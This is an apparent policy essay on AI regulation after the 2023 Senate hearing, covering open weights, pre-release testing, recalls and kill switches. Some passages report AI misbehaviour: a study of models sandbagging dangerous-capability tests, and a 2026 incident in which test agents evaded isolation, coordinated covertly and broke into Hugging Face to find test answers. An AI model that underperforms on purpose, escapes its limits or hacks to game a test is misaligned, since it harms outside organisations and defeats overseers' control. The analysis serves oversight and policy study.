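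The comparison with enriched uranium is persuasive about warnings, since a licence that forbids misuse won't stop a terrorist, but it fits the models themselves less well. Enriched uranium has no household use, whereas people use language models mostly for harmless work, and developers who had to pay for every misuse would withhold many useful models. Liability also deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. A pandemic could cost trillions of dollars, far more than most developers are worth, and a hobbyist with no assets has even less reason to fear a lawsuit. Liability is therefore the weakest deterrent against the disasters that most worried the witnesses.

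### The senators' letter to Meta

On 6 June 2023, seven weeks before the hearing, Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the release of the company's language model LLaMA (U.S. Senate, 2023). Meta had offered it to approved researchers in February, but within days anyone could download the complete model on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network.

The senators argued that Meta should have expected LLaMA to leak, and that it appeared to have made no meaningful assessment of the risk beforehand. They also complained that Meta had done little to stop the model from helping with crime. ChatGPT refused to write a note pretending to be someone's son who needed money, but LLaMA wrote it. The senators asked how many researchers Meta had approved and how it had vetted them. They also asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's own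 servers, and whether it had a policy on when a model is too capable to publish. They gave Meta until 15 June to answer.

In VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*, defenders of open models said the letter was itself a threat. Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science. Later that month, VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries* described the company as moving towards a wider release, and Meta published a second version of LLaMA in July. At the hearing, Blumenthal acknowledged that this version came with more documentation of its safety work, but he suspected that business decisions were driving Meta's agenda. Meta went ahead with the release despite the letter, though the letter may have encouraged the extra documentation.

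### The case for open models

The senators fairly summarised the case for open access in their letter. They wrote that it lets a larger community find and fix vulnerabilities, and allows kinds of research that are harder with closed systems. They also warned that centralising AI could stifle competition and entrench the largest companies, the outcome Hawley most feared.

The argument from research is strong where researchers need to change the model itself, for instance to test whether its safeguards survive retraining. It is weaker for studies of behaviour, because outsiders can test closed models without having the weights, as Palisade did with several in its experiments on shutdown.

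Open research has also produced a partial answer to Amodei's challenge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered texts about biological threats out of their models' training data. The models resisted extensive attempts to teach them the missing knowledge, but they could still use dangerous information supplied in the conversation, for example through a search tool. They were also much smaller than frontier models.

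On competition, Amodei was right that the companies releasing the largest models were not small developers, but small companies benefit from the releases. A business with its own copy of a model doesn't have to pay a larger rival for each use, and the rival can't cut off its access.

Defenders also argue that critics should measure how much risk a model adds to what people can already do. In the senators' example, a swindler doesn't need LLaMA to write a short note asking for money, although it would help him write thousands of different ones. The senators themselves listed crimes people had committed with ChatGPT, a closed model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argued for comparing open models with existing tools such as search engines, and found that for most kinds of misuse, research was insufficient to show how much risk open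 models added.

This was a good reply to claims that the models of 2023 were already dangerous, but it is less reassuring as a rule for future releases. Nobody can withdraw a published model if researchers later discover that it adds a lot of risk, so developers have to measure the risk before publication. OpenAI did this in August 2025 before releasing its gpt-oss models. Its researchers trained one to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology, and concluded that it would add only marginally to what existing open models could do.

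Even then, the result depends on which model the new one is compared with. If each of ten successive releases adds 10 percent to some dangerous ability, none looks alarming beside the one before it, but together they multiply the ability by about 2.6. Regulators would need to compare a new model with a fixed starting point as well as with its latest rival.

### Open weights after the hearing

American policy later favored openness. In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, recommended that the government monitor open-weight models for risks but not restrict them for the time being. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and encouraged companies to release them.

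The dispute resumed in July 2026 after a surprise breakthrough by Moonshot. Shepard and Eastland reported in *Anthropic’s Amodei rejects open model ban, calls for testing* that Amodei and Huang both warned against an American crackdown on open-weight models. Amodei denied that Anthropic wanted a ban and called for testing. This is broadly consistent with his testimony, in which he objected more to where open releases were heading than to the models of the time.

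The time a company gains by keeping its weights closed depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in November 2024 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about a year. In October 2025, it used its Capabilities Index to estimate an average gap of about three months. The estimates used different methods, so the gap may not have shrunk that much. Developers can also tune open models to do well on public tests, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

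Even a year is short compared with the time it takes to pass a law or build defences. If open models follow three to twelve months behind, one with the biological skills that Anthropic reported for Mythos 5 in June 2026 would appear between September 2026 and June 2027, and its users could remove any safeguards. This estimate assumes that dangerous biological skills spread as fast as general ability, which nobody has shown.

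Bengio's immediate fix relied on there being only a few companies that could train large models. The ones he named to the senators in 2023 were the seven that had just made promises at the White House. Congress could have regulated all seven, but it has no such power over the Chinese company Moonshot. If a ban stopped only American releases, people could download Chinese models instead.

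## The proposal to test and audit models before release

Amodei's second recommendation was a "testing and auditing regime" under which new AI models would have to pass safety tests before the public or any customer could use them.

### The regime Amodei described

Amodei compared AI models to cars and aeroplanes, which are very useful but can kill people if badly designed or misused. In the United States, carmakers certify for themselves that new cars meet federal safety standards, and the government mostly tests cars already on sale. But an airliner can't carry passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has approved its design. Amodei's proposal is much closer to the rule for aircraft. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript, he told Blumenthal that the best case was "prior restraint", with tests that detect a danger before it causes harm.

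In his written statement, Amodei called for tests at regular checkpoints during training as well as before release, so that developers could deal with a dangerous ability before training went too far. The top priority would be threats to national security, including the misuse of biology, computer systems and radiological materials. The tests could also cover bias, misinformation, privacy, child safety, copyright and the ability of autonomous systems to escape control. He said a non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, was already trying to develop tests for escape. Its testing team later became METR.

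In his opening statement, Amodei added that the testers should include third parties and national security experts in government. A company can't easily judge how close a model's answer comes to a working weapon, because much of the relevant knowledge is secret.

Blumenthal had already listed testing and auditing, alongside licensing, among the standards he thought both parties could support. He preferred that a new government body do the work. Neither man explained how testing differs from auditing. In ordinary use, a test examines the model and an audit examines the company, so a company with a dangerous model can still pass an audit. An audit might check, for instance, whether the company ran the tests it reported.

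### One model's path through the regime

Suppose that Congress had enacted the proposal as Amodei wrote it, and that a company then started to train a new model.

Someone would first have to decide which models the law covered. Amodei proposed the regime for "new and more powerful models", but a few lines later he suggested making the tests compulsory for all models. A law covering every model would apply to students' projects, while one covering only models more powerful than any before would exempt a rival's equally dangerous copy of an existing model. Amodei did not propose a threshold or say who should set one.

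Training would then begin, with tests at "regular" checkpoints. Two months after the hearing, Anthropic interpreted this in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to test whenever effective compute had grown fourfold. In a 100-day training run on a fixed set of chips, the last two tests would fall on days 25 and 100, 75 days apart. If the test on day 25 showed that the model was unexpectedly good at answering questions about dangerous pathogens, Amodei wanted the company to reduce the risk before continuing. He didn't say whether it would have to tell the government, or whether an official could order it to stop.

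Once training ended, the company would add safeguards and outside experts would test the finished model. They would probably want to test it with and without the safeguards, since someone who stole the model could remove them. Amodei suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops standards and measurement methods, should oversee the process. NIST can publish a test, but it isn't a regulator and can't forbid a company to sell a model that fails. Congress would have to give that power to NIST or another agency. Amodei told Hawley that he was open to either a new agency or an existing one, as long as it happened fast.

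The pass mark would probably cause the most argument. Amodei wrote only that models should pass "according to certain standards". A limit on biological uplift can't sensibly be zero, because a model that teaches biology well gives some help to everyone who learns from it. Setting any higher limit means deciding how much extra risk of catastrophe people should accept in return for the benefits, which is a political judgement as much as a scientific one.

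Nuclear regulators set numerical safety standards. Russell told the senators he believed the original standard allowed one major core accident every 10,000 years and had since been tightened to one every 10 million years. Engineers can calculate accident rates because they understand a reactor's materials and design. Russell thought the equivalent understanding of AI was still in its infancy.

If the model failed, the company would presumably alter it and try again. Amodei described no appeals process, though a failure might delay a product that had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. He also did not say whether an approved model would have to be tested again after an update. Without that requirement, a company could get a modest version approved and then make it more capable without further testing.

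### A science in its infancy

Amodei told the senators that the science of testing AI was "in its infancy" and much less developed than the testing of cars and aeroplanes. He added that a model may have to be widely released before all its bad behaviours are revealed, and that this wide release "is what creates the risk".

Tests can miss dangerous behaviour that is rare. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 10,000. A tester who holds 1,000 conversations has less than a 10 percent chance of seeing it, and needs about 30,000 conversations for a 95 percent chance. If the public then has a million conversations a day with the model, it will do the dangerous thing about 100 times a day. Good testers improve their chances by concentrating on the kinds of conversation most likely to produce the behaviour, but this works only if they know which kinds those are.

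Amodei recognised this problem with his own proposal, telling Blumenthal that if nobody could measure the risk, all the regulatory apparatus would be "a rubber stamp". Suppose one new model in ten is dangerous and safe models always pass. If the test catches 90 percent of the dangerous models, about 1 percent of those that pass will be dangerous. If it catches half, the figure is about 5 percent. If it catches none, the figure is still 10 percent, but every dangerous model now has official approval. Customers may trust that approval, and a company may cite it in court, so a compulsory test that can't detect the danger could be worse than no test.

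For this reason, Amodei's third recommendation was public funding for measurement. He wanted Congress to fund NIST and the National AI Research Resource, a proposed public pool of computing power and data for researchers. The resource could support research on testing that was independent of any company. The National Science Foundation opened a pilot version in January 2024.

Testing methods have developed slowly. On 24 November 2026, more than three years after the hearing, the government asked for public comment on NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The period covered by Amodei's forecast of biological uplift had ended that July.

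Amodei was too optimistic about what good measurement would achieve. He told Hawley that once people could measure the benefits and dangers of AI systems, "I feel it's all going to work out well". Measuring a model's dangers can justify not releasing it, but doesn't show anyone how to make it safe.

### Dangers that tests have missed

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and encouraged their bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had no specific test for this fault. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the test scores and a trial with users looked good. Flattery is far less dangerous than a biological attack, but this was the kind of failure Amodei had described, since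 only a wide release showed how serious the problem was.

A developer might also make a dangerous model look harmless, since it wants the model to score low on tests of dangerous knowledge. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij and colleagues, 2024) showed that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus could follow an instruction to do badly on such tests while still doing well on general ones. A regulator would therefore need to check that a model's score reflected its full ability, which is even harder if the model can recognise a test.

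Tests also become less reliable once they are widely distributed. In October 2026, the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the federal testing institute. Scale kept the test data private because, its policy chief said, models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning that they learn the test without learning the general skill. A model might refuse every published question about poisons and still answer a new one. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported that about 30 frontier models answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67 percent. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use, which a test that checked only for recognition would have missed.

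Jake Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, argued instead for safety benchmarks that are public and easy to interpret. Taylor, who established the federal testing institute and now runs an AI company, thought AI was improving much faster than people's ability to check it. His proposal only partly conflicts with Scale's secrecy, because AI testers could publish what they test and how they score it while keeping the upcoming questions secret, as examination boards do.

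Taylor also pointed to a more alarming problem, which emerged in the summer of 2026. Systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked into other organisations' computers during testing. Anthropic disclosed three such breaches on 30 July, and Anadolu Agency reported that the misconfigured tests behind them dated back to April. The tests worked in the sense that they provoked dangerous behaviour, but the testers failed to contain it, and real organisations were breached. A rule that applied only at release would have come too late to prevent this. Amodei's checkpoints might have given earlier warning, but those tests would also have had to be run safely.

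### Who should do the testing

Citing the company that had used graduate students, Blumenthal asked whether the law should set qualifications for testers. Amodei replied that he was "spiritually" very aligned with the idea and that testers needed a very high level of expertise. But he declined to criticise other companies and thought fixed requirements might not be the most important thing. He said testers can honestly believe that a method is reliable and find out later that it isn't. In biology, he said, what mattered most was bringing in world experts and concentrating on a few things, but other fields might need a different approach.

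He therefore wanted the process to have "some living element", so that regulators could replace a test once they learned that it didn't work. He asked the senators to imagine the first few years after the invention of flight, when people looked at big machines and wondered which ones would crash. He wanted the rules to change automatically as people learned more, but admitted that he didn't know the best way to arrange this.

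Congress could require testing by statute and leave the tests themselves to an agency. But a federal agency often needs more than a year to change a binding rule, because it has to publish a proposal and consider public comments. A faster procedure would leave companies less certain about the standard, since a company might start training a model under one test and finish under another. This is unfair to the company, but the alternative may be to approve a model using a test that everyone knows is useless.

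Expertise can also conflict with independence, because the people who know most about a product often work for its maker. The FAA, for example, relies on Boeing employees for much of its certification work. It approved the 737 MAX in 2017, and two of the planes then crashed, killing 346 people. Investigators found that FAA staff had not properly understood a flight-control system that helped cause both crashes. The FAA failed in this way after a century of aviation, so a new AI regulator would probably make worse mistakes.

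Amodei told Blumenthal that testers would probably declare a model safe and turn out to be wrong "at least once, and unfortunately, perhaps repeatedly". For that reason, he also supported Russell's idea of recalling dangerous models.

### Whether strict standards would slow AI down

Amodei admitted that strict tests might slow AI companies substantially, which was unusual for the head of one. He wrote that a slowdown "may be a necessary outcome" because AI systems were hard to control even when developers put safety first. He left this out of his opening statement, and no senator asked him about it. Blumenthal said he didn't expect a pause in AI development, because the industry was in a "gold rush".

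Amodei hoped instead that companies would race to be the first able to release the next generation of AI safely. Whether that happens depends on how hard the safety problem is. If companies can solve it with more money and effort, a strict standard gives them a strong reason to do so, as emission limits did for carmakers. If nobody knows how to solve it, the standard stops them from releasing new models. Amodei's own description of the science makes the slowdown look more likely, at least at first.

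Anthropic's later positions are hard to reconcile. In its September 2023 policy, it promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, a voluntary version of what Amodei had asked Congress to impose on everyone. California's Senate Bill 1047 would have forbidden the release of a powerful model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and required yearly outside audits. In July 2024, Anthropic asked legislators to narrow the state's power under the bill to punish developers before any harm had occurred, arguing that nobody yet knew enough to write detailed rules. Amodei had also told the Senate that the science was immature, but there he used this as a reason to fund it alongside compulsory tests. After the bill was amended, he wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

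In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to taking in evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

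The argument behind most of this is consistent. A company that pauses alone loses ground to rivals who may be less careful, whereas a rule that binds every company leaves their order unchanged. Amodei's statement to the Senate was about such a rule, so dropping a unilateral pledge doesn't contradict it. But the old pledge had been one of the few standards in the industry that could stop a company from going ahead. The new condition requires a significant lead, which a company in a close race never has, so it excuses the company from pausing when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. The evaluators can partly make up for this by telling outsiders what is happening, if the companies let them speak freely.

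### What American law requires

As of late November 2026, no federal law required a model to pass a safety test before release. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came closest. It required companies to notify the government of any training run above 10²⁶ calculations, about five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, and to share the results of their red teaming. A company that reported bad results could still release the model. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025.

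Some states then passed their own laws. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on their assessment of catastrophic risks when they release a new frontier model. They must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. But the law doesn't set a safety standard that models must meet. Each company writes its own and may revise it, as long as it publishes the change and the reasons. This gives some legal force to promises that used to be voluntary, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

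New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have been a kind of pass standard. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. Developers will have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but their models won't have to pass a state test.

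Congress might override such state laws. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) described a bipartisan draft from around June 2026 that would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily displace certain state laws. The European Union's regulators have stronger powers over models on the European market, but they don't run a compulsory test before release either.

### The federal testing institute

The government tests unreleased models with the companies' permission. In 2023, the Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute inside NIST, the agency Amodei had suggested. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the institute in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, according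 to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

By then the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models that the companies had not released. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, and government experts can run tests in classified settings. In these respects the arrangement is very close to the one Amodei described, but a company may decline to take part and may release its model whatever the testers find. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* pointed out that Congress had not given the institute a permanent legal basis.

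The institute also has a small budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to an Associated Press story carried in América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca* in November 2026. Russell had told the senators in 2023 that about $10 billion a month was going into AGI start-ups. At that rate, the start-ups received about 1,000 times the institute's annual budget each month. Testing a model costs far less than building one, so the budgets needn't be equal, but $10 million a year falls well short of the investment in measurement that Amodei wanted.

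The institute has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026, the administration forced out Collin Burns after four days, and his successor resigned after a few months. Burns had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI and had given up his Anthropic shares to take the job, but White House officials worried about his ties to Anthropic, with which they were in dispute. His case shows how hard it is to find a tester with the necessary expertise whom everyone accepts as independent.

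In August, members of Congress began to ask why the institute had suddenly stopped publishing reports on the safety of AI systems. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that in October the administration was planning to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House. Critics feared that politicians might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring the institute more influence and money. Both could be right. Officials can still use secret results, but customers and state regulators can't, and outsiders can't judge whether the tests were any good.

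### The June order and the September accord

In May 2026, the Trump administration was reportedly considering compulsory reviews of new models. In the order he signed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump instead asked officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. One clause states that nothing in that part of the order authorises a compulsory licence or approval for new models.

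The National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic intelligence, decides which models the framework covers, using a classified test of their hacking skills. The test does not cover biology, Amodei's greatest worry. The 30 days may be enough to run existing tests but probably not to invent new ones, since Anthropic and its experts had spent six months on their study of biological risks. The government completed the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

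Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before deployment. That description overlooks the institute's agreements of the previous month, but the firm is right that the order sets up substantial procedures, which Congress could later make compulsory.

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, criticises the design of the testing system because the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. The federation proposed using federally funded research centres as independent assessors, because they already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. This would partly reconcile secret tests with outside scrutiny, though it would take some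 extra time.

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company agrees to monitor its models during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check that its controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

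The accord improves on the White House pledges of 2023, which did not specify who would audit the companies, and its monitoring during training resembles Amodei's checkpoints. But the auditor checks whether a company's controls work as the company intends, and a model doesn't have to pass any test or audit before release. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the accord provides for no government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. The companies will meet regularly to work out the standards themselves, whereas ordinary companies, which also pay their auditors, don't write the accounting rules.

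## The proposal to shut off and recall dangerous systems

Amodei had conceded that tests before release would sometimes miss a danger, so lawmakers also have to decide what happens when a system already in use misbehaves. Russell, who gave the most definite answer at the hearing, wanted Congress to ban certain behaviour and any system that broke the rules to be taken off the market.

### Russell's four rules

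According to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript, Russell's opening statement proposed four ways to "move fast and fix things". People would have an absolute right to know whether they are dealing with a person or a machine. No algorithm would be allowed to decide to kill a human being, particularly one attached to nuclear weapons. Every system would have a kill switch, which its operator would have to use if the system broke into other computers or copied itself. Regulators would recall systems that broke rules against anything "from defaming real individuals to helping terrorists build biological weapons".

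In his written statement, Russell added to the first rule that people might need better ways to prove their identity online, so that a machine couldn't easily impersonate a particular person. The rule against killing came from debates about military weapons, but he gave a civilian example, a door camera with a gun to deter intruders. In its simplest form, the rule would forbid computers to control any device designed to inflict physical harm. That is easy to apply to door cameras, but taken literally it would also disarm most modern combat aircraft. Blumenthal remarked later in the hearing that the newest ones "basically fly on computers". Russell suggested in a footnote that governments start with nuclear launches, because the United States and China had both said that AI should not make that decision. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of it.

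Russell called the kill switch a "termination obligation" and took it from guidelines by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a non-profit. Providers would need a "demonstrably effective mechanism" for stopping a system and any copies or other active programs it had created. They would have to use the mechanism if they detected certain conditions, such as self-replication.

He wrote that a system showing unacceptable behaviour should be removed from the market immediately, and that its provider might also pay a fine. His examples of such behaviour were self-replication, breaking into other computers, giving guidance on biological and chemical weapons, and defamation. He also suggested a rule against revealing secret information that had ended up in the training data. He described these rules as necessary for safety but not sufficient, because a system could obey all of them and still do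 harm.

Russell's rules would punish a false story about a radio host in the same way as helping someone start a pandemic. This seems odd, but the rules only require a regulator to recognise a forbidden act after it has happened. They don't require anyone to define which systems threaten humanity, which Russell had admitted nobody could do.

### Using the developers' own money

Blumenthal asked whether a new government body could develop countermeasures against dangerous AI. Russell supported the idea but said no agency could match the developers' resources. He believed $10 billion a month was going into AGI start-ups, about ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation. In his written statement, he gave a lower figure of $20 billion in the first three months of 2023, or a little under $7 billion a month.

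He thought the threat of recall could redirect some of this money. A company would have to keep a recalled system off the market until it could show that the system "will never do that again", and might go out of business in the meantime. It would therefore have a strong reason to find out how its systems work and to redesign any it couldn't understand.

Recall might work better than a fine. To use invented numbers, suppose a company earns $12 billion a year from one model. A fine of 3 percent of that revenue would cost $360 million, while six months off the market would cost $6 billion. If the company sees a one-in-ten chance of punishment, it should be willing to spend up to $36 million on safety research to avoid the fine and up to $600 million to avoid the recall. The government wouldn't need to fund that research or choose its methods.

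The threat would be weaker against a company like Google or Meta, which earns most of its money from advertising. A regulator might also hesitate to recall a model that hospitals and banks depended on, and the company would know this. More seriously, a company loses money only if somebody discovers the breach, so the threat also gives it a reason to keep quiet about breaches or avoid looking for them. Russell partly recognised this, telling Blumenthal that "there has to be that reporting step happening first".

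### Incident reports and ignored recalls

Blumenthal proposed requiring AI companies to report incidents. He pointed out that the FAA collects reports of accidents and failures, whereas an AI company could keep an "Oh, my God, how did that happen?" incident entirely secret. When he asked whether the witnesses favoured the requirement, they nodded, and Bengio said "Absolutely". Amodei saw important trade-offs in many areas of AI regulation but didn't think this was one of them. Anthropic was already trying out a process for disclosing its biological findings, although he said it was mainly meant to alert other companies, not the public.

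Amodei supported recall as a backstop when tests fail, and spoke of "recalling things" or "modifying things". Modifying is much milder than recalling, because the company can go on selling the model during the repair. Under Russell's rule, the company would have to prove that the repair worked before it could sell the model again.

Blumenthal and Hawley had both been state attorneys general, and Blumenthal remembered from that job that many consumers ignored recalls. He wanted a recall with "teeth" and "a cop on the AI beat" to enforce it. Consumers ignoring recalls is more of a problem with cars than with chatbots, because a car's owner has to take it to a garage, while a chatbot usually runs on its maker's computers. The maker can replace it overnight, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. But nobody can recall a model whose weights are public.

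If a regulator recalled a popular chatbot, many of its users would probably protest. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5, and users objected so strongly that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Russell had written that millions of people relied on chatbots as their main emotional contact, which left them vulnerable to changes in the software.

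### A thousand breaches a day

Russell's rule is much harder to apply to a language model than to a car, because the model's errors are a matter of probability. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot gives a billion answers a day and one in a million defames somebody. That would be 1,000 breaches a day, so the regulator would have to withdraw the chatbot on its first day. If the company made it a thousand times more accurate, it would still defame one person a day. To limit breaches to one a year, it could give no more than one defamatory answer in 365 billion.

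No company could demonstrate this by testing. By the same arithmetic as for rare dangers in pre-release tests, a company would need about 1.1 trillion answers without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below one in 365 billion. That is three years of the chatbot's traffic, and someone would have to check that every answer was true.

"Never again" could mean merely that the same mistake won't recur. Russell's examples of defamation included ChatGPT's false statements that an American law professor had committed sexual harassment and that an Australian mayor had been convicted of paying bribes. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer when it was about to write either man's name. This prevented it from repeating the accusations, but protected nobody else and made ChatGPT useless for harmless questions about the two men.

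A more workable reading is that the company must keep breaches below a set rate, with a far stricter limit for help with weapons than for defamation. Nuclear regulators treat accidents this way. But someone would have to decide how many false accusations a day are acceptable, and even counting them would be hard, because a false statement isn't always defamation in law. Russell also mentioned a radio host who was suing OpenAI over a made-up claim of embezzlement, but a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the journalist who had received the claim didn't believe it.

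Russell expected developers to reply that language models have no notion of truth and are just trying to help. He told the senators, "This is no excuse." His written statement compared AI with nuclear power, aviation, medicines and sandwiches, which he had heard were subject to far more rules than AI. In each case the provider must show that the product meets safety criteria before selling it. "If that's not possible, so be it," he wrote, apparently willing to let the rule take language models off the market until somebody built better ones.

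That is consistent, but it is hard to imagine Congress agreeing to it once hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots. A regulator who didn't want to withdraw every chatbot would have to choose which breaches to punish. Every company would then depend on the regulator's goodwill, and Blumenthal warned at the hearing that agencies often become captives of the industries they regulate.

### Provably safe AI

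Russell hoped that companies would eventually replace these systems with ones whose safety they could prove mathematically, and that governments could then require such designs. He listed four lines of research. One develops machines that learn what people want, as in the off-switch game. Another, which he called "formal oracle" methods, restricts a system to provably sound reasoning. A third, "well-founded AI", builds systems from parts with a clear meaning, so that engineers can work out how the whole behaves from how the parts behave. The fourth is formal methods, an established field in which computer scientists prove that programs do what their designers specified. Russell thought this field had far too little contact with AI research.

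A formal oracle could output that the Australian mayor had been convicted only if this followed from its records, so it wouldn't make up a conviction as ChatGPT did. But if its records contained a mistaken newspaper report of a conviction, a valid proof could still produce a defamatory answer, because the proof doesn't check whether the records are true.

Critics make the same objection more generally. In a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argued that a proof applies to symbols, so its guarantees about the physical world are only as good as the symbols' description of it. For instance, proving that an AI system will never help make a harmful molecule would require a far more detailed model of the human body than any that exists.

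Russell, Bengio and others had set out a plan that year in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It combines a model of the world, a statement of which effects are acceptable, and a program that checks the AI system against both. The paper allows for proofs that harm is very unlikely rather than impossible, which answers part of the objection. But the hardest work is then building the world model and deciding which effects are acceptable, and nobody had come close to doing either for a general-purpose assistant by late 2026. The leading models were still the opaque kind that Russell wanted to replace.

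His two proposals also depend on each other. Legislators are unlikely to threaten the whole industry with recall until there is something to replace its products, and companies have little reason to pay for a replacement until they face that threat. Narrower proofs seem a better place to start, since proving that a program cannot send data to the internet is much easier than proving that it will never defame anyone.

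### The break-ins of 2026

The kill switch was meant for an AI system that broke into other computers, which seemed a remote possibility in 2023. Blumenthal asked about AutoGPT, a program that used ordinary chatbots to take actions on the internet. Amodei answered that such systems were not particularly effective yet but "may be a taste of the future". Three years later, AI agents from several companies had broken into computers outside those companies during tests.

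In the largest case, OpenAI had deliberately reduced its models' safeguards while testing how well they could attack software. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, and most were supposed to work alone. They got around both restrictions and left one another messages on an improvised board. In July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, to look for answers to the test. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that more than 700 agents took part in the attack.

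OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to a research model that the company never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a less capable model, played a smaller part. No human had directed the agents to attack Hugging Face, and some of them recognised the problem. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", then added that it could still help find a solution.

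The agents persisted partly because of the test itself. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack came from those 198. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded some earlier cheating, which may have encouraged more.

The dates show how long it took people to notice and respond:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed |
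|---|---|---|
| 13 May | Agents took over two Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site | An outside researcher, months later |
| 26 May | Agents reached the open internet | A team inside OpenAI |
| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded an internal service, which OpenAI repaired before restarting the tests | OpenAI's security staff, whose leaders did not know of the message board |
| 11–12 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's servers | Hugging Face, which stopped them and announced the attack on 16 July |
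| 19 July | OpenAI began to stop the tests | OpenAI's monitoring system |

OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed this the next day. The first row comes from The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. Researchers who reviewed that evidence stressed that the May probing did not seem to have led to a breach.

OpenAI therefore took 54 days to stop the tests after first seeing unauthorised internet access. The alarm came eight days after the agents entered Hugging Face's servers and three days after Hugging Face's public announcement. Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* reports that the agents had done much of their work on the servers within 13 hours, and quotes OpenAI's concession that "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks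 before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

OpenAI then deactivated and encrypted the research model, restricted researchers' access to it, and delayed some of its training (OpenAI, 2026). The company doesn't cite a legal duty for any of these steps, and no federal law required them. Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed its own breaches, which dated back to April.

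### What a kill switch would have changed

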